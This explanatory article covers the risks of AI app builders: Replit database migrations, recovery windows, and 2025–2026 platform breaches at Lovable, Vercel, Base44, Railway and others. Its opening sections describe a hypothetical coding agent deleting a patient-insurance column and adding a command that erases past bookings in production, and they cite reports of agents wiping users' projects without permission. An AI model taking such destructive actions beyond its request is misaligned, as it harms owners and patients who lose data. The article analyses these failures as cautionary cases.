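In production, the command would erase the insurance numbers of 2,000 patients. The owner had only wanted a shorter form.

Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit generates commands like this one by using drizzle-kit to compare the two databases' structures, so the agent doesn't write them. A fixed comparison is more predictable than asking a model to write the change, but it doesn't check whether the agent should have deleted the column.

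Replit warns the owner about changes that could remove data, lets her test the app on a temporary copy of production, and waits for her approval. In this case, the test would probably succeed, because the agent has removed the field from both the form and the database and patients can still book normally. The owner would notice the loss only if she looked for the old insurance numbers, so her main protection is the warning. The agent could have avoided the risk by removing the field from the form and leaving the column in the database.

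A post on Replit's forum, *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, describes a similar problem. The database changes proposed during publishing would have deleted a column called `idempotency_key` from three tables. The user explained that these columns prevented duplicate transactions and blamed an outdated record of the database structure, though nothing in the post confirms that diagnosis. This user recognized the danger, but an owner who didn't know what the columns did might have clicked "Approve". Nine days after contacting support, the user was still waiting for help.

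In another forum thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user had turned on a setting to ignore database changes but still got a dialog about conflicts. The databases differed intentionally, with 84 tables in development and 71 in production. The user couldn't tell whether clicking "Submit" would change the live database.

Publishing also copies row-level security rules to production, so a structural change can cause harm without deleting anything. If the agent opened the bookings table to everyone while trying to fix an error in development, publishing could expose real patients' bookings. A warning about data loss might not catch this.

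Publishing doesn't copy triggers, which are small programs that run when data changes. If the agent built one that saved a copy of every deleted booking, the owner could test it successfully in development and then find that production didn't have it.

The published app's own code can also change live data, because the app needs that access to take bookings. Suppose the agent adds this cleanup command to run whenever the app starts:

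```
delete from bookings where start_time < now();
```

The command clears out old test bookings in development, but in production it deletes the clinic's record of every past appointment. The code the agent wrote connects to the production database, although the agent itself never does. Replit's review of structural changes wouldn't catch the command, because it deletes rows without changing the table's structure.

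### Recovery windows and the order of repair

How long the owner has to recover data depends on what they lost. The figures for production data are as of July 2026, and the recovery period for a removed database is as of October.

| Loss | Recovery period | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Development data, all plans | Any checkpoint the agent created | Rollback with "Database" selected |
| Production data, Core plan | Up to 7 days | Restore to a chosen time |
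| Production data, Pro and Teams plans | Up to 28 days | Restore to a chosen time |
| An entire production database the owner removed | 7 days | Contact Replit Support |

Replit doesn't list how long it keeps history on its free or Enterprise plans. An owner who moves from Pro to Core keeps only seven days of history, so she should check for missing data before downgrading.

A lost column may go unnoticed for longer than a missing table. If the clinic uses insurance numbers only for claims at the end of each quarter, even 28 days may be too short to notice the loss. The owner could export the column before publishing the change, which would also let her put the numbers back without restoring the whole database.

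If she restores the production database, the app's code will still be the newer version without the insurance field. Replit tells users to restore the database first, then roll the app back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. She should select "Database" during the rollback. Otherwise the development database will still lack the column, and Replit will presumably propose deleting the column from production again the next time she publishes.

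### Effects that restoration can't undo

Restoring a database doesn't undo emails, payments or leaks, and it can leave the app's records inconsistent with those in other services. For example, an agent might cancel forty real appointments in a clinic's app by mistake, causing the app to refund the deposits through Stripe. If the owner then restores the database to its state before the cancellations, the app will show forty paid deposits, even though the patients have already been refunded.

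If the app records which patients have received a reminder, the same restoration could make it text some of them twice, because the earlier copy of the database may list them as still waiting. Before bringing the restored app back online, the owner should pause automatic messages and compare the bookings with her Stripe account.

Researchers are trying to make more of an agent's work reversible. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, notes that an agent's changes soon spread beyond database tables into the wider computing environment. The lab has released two open-source systems, StateFork and Waypoint, that save and restore entire environments. These could recover files and settings that a database restoration misses, but they can't recall a text message already delivered to a patient's phone.

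### Data loss on other platforms and tools

Base44, another app builder, also let unfinished work affect live data. Seisoku Support complained to Base44 that any change to the database directly affected the production website, and requested a completely separate preview database. Base44 has marked the request as completed.

Developers have reported losses with other coding agents too. flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* cites press reports of Reddit users who said Google's Antigravity had wiped parts of their projects without permission. These secondhand accounts don't establish what caused the losses. In March 2026, Grigorev, a Claude Code user, told Fortune (2026) that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes and add safeguards to their work.

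Replit's separation of databases doesn't protect people who use Antigravity or Claude Code. They have to limit the agent themselves, by giving it a read-only password or one that works only on a test database.

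## Incidents in which the platform exposed projects or credentials

Lemkin lost his data because of something the agent did. The company that runs an app builder can also expose an app when neither the agent nor the owner has made a mistake. Suppose every rule on the clinic's patient table is correct and its Stripe key is in protected storage. Lovable still holds the app's source code, the owner's conversation with the agent, the stored key and the ability to publish new versions. If Lovable's own systems fail, a stranger may get some of these. No scan of the app will find the fault, because the fault isn't in the app. (CVE-2025-48757 was a separate matter, since it concerned the generated apps.)

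### The Lovable projects that any account could open

On April 20, 2026, a security researcher posting on X as @weezerOSINT reported that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' projects. The fault was in Lovable's API, the interface through which programs request project data. A simplified request might look like this:

```
GET /projects/4821/source
Authorization: Bearer any-valid-login-token
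```

Before answering a request for project 4821, the server should check that the token belongs to a real user and that this user may open the project. SQ Magazine (2026) reports that the second check was missing. Security specialists call this fault broken object-level authorization.

A person could reach another Lovable user's source code and database credentials with as few as five requests, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026). One affected project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit. Its exposed data included people's names, job titles, LinkedIn profiles and Stripe customer IDs.

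Lovable gave its fullest account two days later, in Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). It differs from the researcher's on several points:

| Point | The researcher | Lovable, April 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | Every project created before November 2025 | Public projects only, and only for users who had the project link |
| Data exposed | Source code, chats, database credentials, customer data | Source code and chats |
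| Cause | Lovable added ownership checks only for new projects | A change in February undid earlier protections |
| First report to Lovable | March 3 | February 22 |

The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* (2026) quotes the researcher's evidence for a partial repair, a test of two projects by the same developer. The API blocked access to one from April 2026 but returned all the code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. Lovable's account could also explain this result. New projects had been private by default since late 2025, so the newer project may have been private and the older one public. The quoted posts don't give either project's visibility setting, so the test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

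The disagreement over data is partly about whether to count data that someone could reach with exposed credentials. If a developer has written a database password into the source code, anyone who gets the code also gets the password, and perhaps access to customer records. Lovable says the incident never affected its built-in backend, but other data could still have been exposed if a project's code or chat contained a working key.

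The widely reported figure of 48 days is the time from the researcher's report on March 3 to the public disclosure. According to Lovable's own dates, the first valid report came 57 days before the disclosure, and the projects had been open for 76 days.

### How Lovable's explanation changed

In its first statement, on April 20, Lovable denied that it had suffered a data breach and blamed unclear documentation of what "public" meant. It said that chats on public projects had once been visible but no longer were, and that the visibility of the projects' code was "intentional behavior".

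Later that day, Lovable apologized for this statement and gave a different explanation. It said it had accidentally made the chats visible again while unifying permissions in February. Researchers had reported the problem through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for Lovable, but HackerOne's reviewers had closed the reports because they thought the chats were meant to be visible.

On April 22, Lovable took responsibility for that mistake too, because it had given the reviewers the outdated documentation they relied on. In its first statement, Lovable had called access to public projects' code consistent and by design, but in the third it said it had closed API access to the code in March 2025 and reopened it by accident.

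Lovable repaired the fault within two hours of the public report, and could presumably have made the same repair in February. That makes the closed reports the most damaging part of the affair. The company now plans to update the reviewers' instructions whenever a product change affects access to user data.

### Public projects and public websites

Lovable has two separate visibility settings. Project visibility controls who can open the project in the editor and see its code, chat and unpublished changes. Website access controls who can visit the published app. So the clinic can have a website that any patient can visit and a project that only the owner can open.

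When Lovable launched in November 2024, free projects were public by default, and users had to pay to make them private. Many users didn't understand this. Lovable wanted people to learn by looking at one another's projects, much as programmers browse public code on GitHub. Until March 2025, anyone who "remixed" a public project (made their own copy to build on) also got its full chat history.

Lovable acknowledged that many people thought "Public" and "Private" controlled who could visit their app, and called the misunderstanding reasonable. A programmer might have recognized the comparison with GitHub, but a clinic owner choosing a setting was probably thinking about whether patients could reach the booking page.

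An owner who makes a project private may assume that its website is private too, but anyone with the address may still be able to open it. Axios reports that employees without security training are publishing internal tools this way, often without their company's oversight. After the April incident, Lovable made existing public projects private, except for its official templates, and began redesigning the visibility settings.

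### What a chat history can contain

Suppose the clinic also has an older patient database with another host, and the booking app can't connect to it. The owner pastes the error into the chat:

```
connection failed:
postgresql://admin:Summer2026@db.clinic.example/patients
```

The text between `admin:` and `@` is the database password. The agent corrects the connection and saves the password as a secret, so the finished code doesn't contain it and a code scan finds nothing. But the password is still in the chat, and anyone who can read the conversation can try to log in with it.

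Chats also hold information that no secret detector is designed to find. The owner might write that Marco Testa can't cancel his Thursday appointment, and mention why he is seeing the doctor. She might ask whether the refund function is safe and get a detailed explanation of how to abuse it. The researcher similarly said that Lovable's users paste error logs, discuss their business and share credentials in chat.

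An owner whose project was public between February 3 and April 20 should therefore replace every key or password she has ever pasted into its chat, including any that Lovable later moved into protected storage. Doing so won't protect what she wrote about Mr. Testa.

### Vercel's stolen variables

Because v0 keeps its apps' variables on Vercel, a breach there could expose keys that a v0 user has stored correctly. In its bulletin on a breach in April 2026, Vercel (2026) describes this sequence:

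1. The attacker compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used.
2. Through that tool's access to Google Workspace, the attacker took over the employee's Google account.
3. The Google account gave the attacker access to the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there, the attacker reached one of Vercel's internal environments, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that weren't marked "sensitive".

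v0's agent plays no part in this account, and neither does any code it wrote.

Vercel's customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that no one can read its value back. Vercel's systems can turn other variables back into readable text, which helped the attacker. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had accessed sensitive variables, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026).

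Accounts differ on whether Vercel had encrypted the other variables. The security company Trend Micro (2026) described them as unencrypted at rest, meaning in storage. But SANS, a security training organization, quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying the company stores all customer variables "fully encrypted at rest". Vercel's bulletin supports Rauch, since it indicates that the attacker had to decrypt the variables. Encryption at rest gives little protection against an intruder who can use a system that decrypts values on request.

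Vercel's bulletin uses "non-sensitive" to describe how a customer stored a value, so exposing a "non-sensitive" value could still cause harm. If the clinic's Stripe key had been stored as an ordinary variable, the attacker might have read it. Vercel told customers to treat such keys as potentially exposed and has since promised stronger defaults for variables.

Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts, but didn't publish totals. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others confirmed that the attacker hadn't tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. Tampering with packages such as Next.js, which developers around the world build on, could have spread the attack to apps hosted elsewhere. Vercel closed the incident on October 16.

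### Base44's open registration

In July 2025, the security company Wiz found a way into private apps on Base44, which the website company Wix had recently bought. Some businesses had restricted their apps to invited employees, who signed in through the company's single sign-on (SSO), a shared login for all its work tools. Wiz got past this with two of Base44's own API addresses:

```
api/apps/{app_id}/auth/register
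api/apps/{app_id}/auth/verify-otp
```

The first created an account from an email address and password, and the second confirmed it with a code sent to that address. Neither required a login or checked whether the app accepted new users. An attacker otherwise needed only the app's ID, which was visible in the app's web address. With a confirmed account, Wiz could sign in through the app's normal sign-in page.

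If the clinic had run its staff app on Base44, a stranger could have joined as if they were an employee and read the bookings. Wiz confirmed the flaw in several business apps, including some that handled personal data and human resources.

The labels on Base44's access settings were also confusing. According to Wiz, a setting called "Private with Beta authentication" still let anyone sign up, so only the SSO option was really private.

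Wiz reported the flaw on July 9 and verified the repair the next day. Base44 now checks an app's privacy setting before it registers a user. All the apps shared one sign-in system, so the flaw had put every private app at risk, and Base44 protected them all with one repair that required no action by their owners. Faulty access rules in separate generated apps are much harder to fix, since someone has to correct each app.

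### The attacks of autumn 2026

In October 2026, attackers broke into several services that people use to build or host software with AI. Inc. Russia reported that Wiz called the attacks "Black October". Most of these companies host apps rather than write them, but they hold the same kinds of keys as Lovable or v0.

At Railway, a hosting service, attackers used an unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' apps. They copied some of Railway's internal code and studied it to find a second flaw, which gave them the credentials for decrypting customers' variables. Railway estimates that this could have exposed variables in at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, and Railway's engineers fought them for about 26 hours.

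Zeabur, a hosting service popular with people who build apps with AI, had two breaches within months. The second affected 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million environment variable records, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). Zeabur believes credentials stolen in the first breach, in August, may have enabled the second. Within days, the company announced that it would close by December 31.

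In another case, on November 12, an attacker copied production credentials from Defang, which deploys apps to customers' cloud accounts (Defang, 2026). Defang had given its GitHub testing integration more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the integration to add code to one of Defang's repositories and label that code as a release. Defang's production environment trusted the label and ran the code with access to the credentials. Some of these credentials could also be used against customers' GitHub repositories and cloud accounts. Defang confirmed the attack on November 23.

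### What would have limited each case

Making projects private by default would have helped most at Lovable, because the faulty change in February exposed only public projects. It would not have helped at Base44, where the flaw bypassed the private setting.

Marking every key as sensitive would apparently have protected Vercel's customers. This protection is limited, because an app can't use a key unless some part of the platform can decrypt it. At Railway, the attackers got the credentials for decrypting stored values, so hiding those values from the people who manage an app might not have helped.

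Narrow permissions limit the damage a stolen credential can do. If Defang's test integration had been unable to change production settings or publish releases, the attacker would have needed another route. The clinic owner can limit the damage by using a restricted Stripe key and setting a spending cap on any AI key.

Base44 and Lovable differed most clearly in how they handled reports. Base44 repaired its flaw within a day of the report, while Lovable left its own open for almost two months after the first report. The Next Web reports that Lovable also closed a February support ticket from Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, without responding. Khan had found 16 vulnerabilities in an educational app featured on Lovable's Discover page. The vulnerabilities were in the app, not in Lovable's own systems, and exposed 18,697 user records.

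Of these measures, only replacing keys still works after a theft. Vercel warns customers to replace their keys before deleting a project or account, because deletion doesn't disable a stolen key. To replace keys quickly, the clinic owner needs a list of the services her app uses, kept outside the platform.

### Exposure and actual misuse

| Case | Known access by outsiders | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|
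| Lovable | The researcher opened other users' projects | Not established |
| Vercel | An attacker decrypted customers' variables | Vercel's bulletin doesn't describe any use of the stolen keys |
| Base44 | Wiz registered for private apps | Wix found none |
| Railway | Attackers gained the ability to decrypt variables | About $740,000 of fraudulent AI use |
| Northflank | The host told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all variables | Customers reported unauthorized use of AI keys |

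Lovable was still reviewing who had viewed the exposed projects when it published its account on April 22, so the lack of a finding does not show that no harm occurred. Base44's result is more reassuring, but it comes from Wix's own investigation, and Wix limited it to what it had seen "so far". Wiz advised owners to check their app's analytics for unfamiliar registrations.

The clearest misuse involves keys to AI services, which hackers have been stealing to run AI models at someone else's expense, a practice called "LLM-jacking", according to Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026). Railway, a hosting service, promised to cover its customers' losses if the AI companies wouldn't. At Northflank, another hosting service, the number of affected customers was still unknown when Bot Mutiny published *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All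 Secrets After Breach* (2026). OpenCode, a coding tool, warned that a breach might have exposed the AI keys of 1.4% of its Console users, The Hacker News reports in *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

AI keys may dominate these reports partly because their theft is easy to notice. Use of the clinic's stolen AI key shows up as charges on its next bill, whereas the owner may learn that someone copied the patient table only if the data turns up elsewhere.
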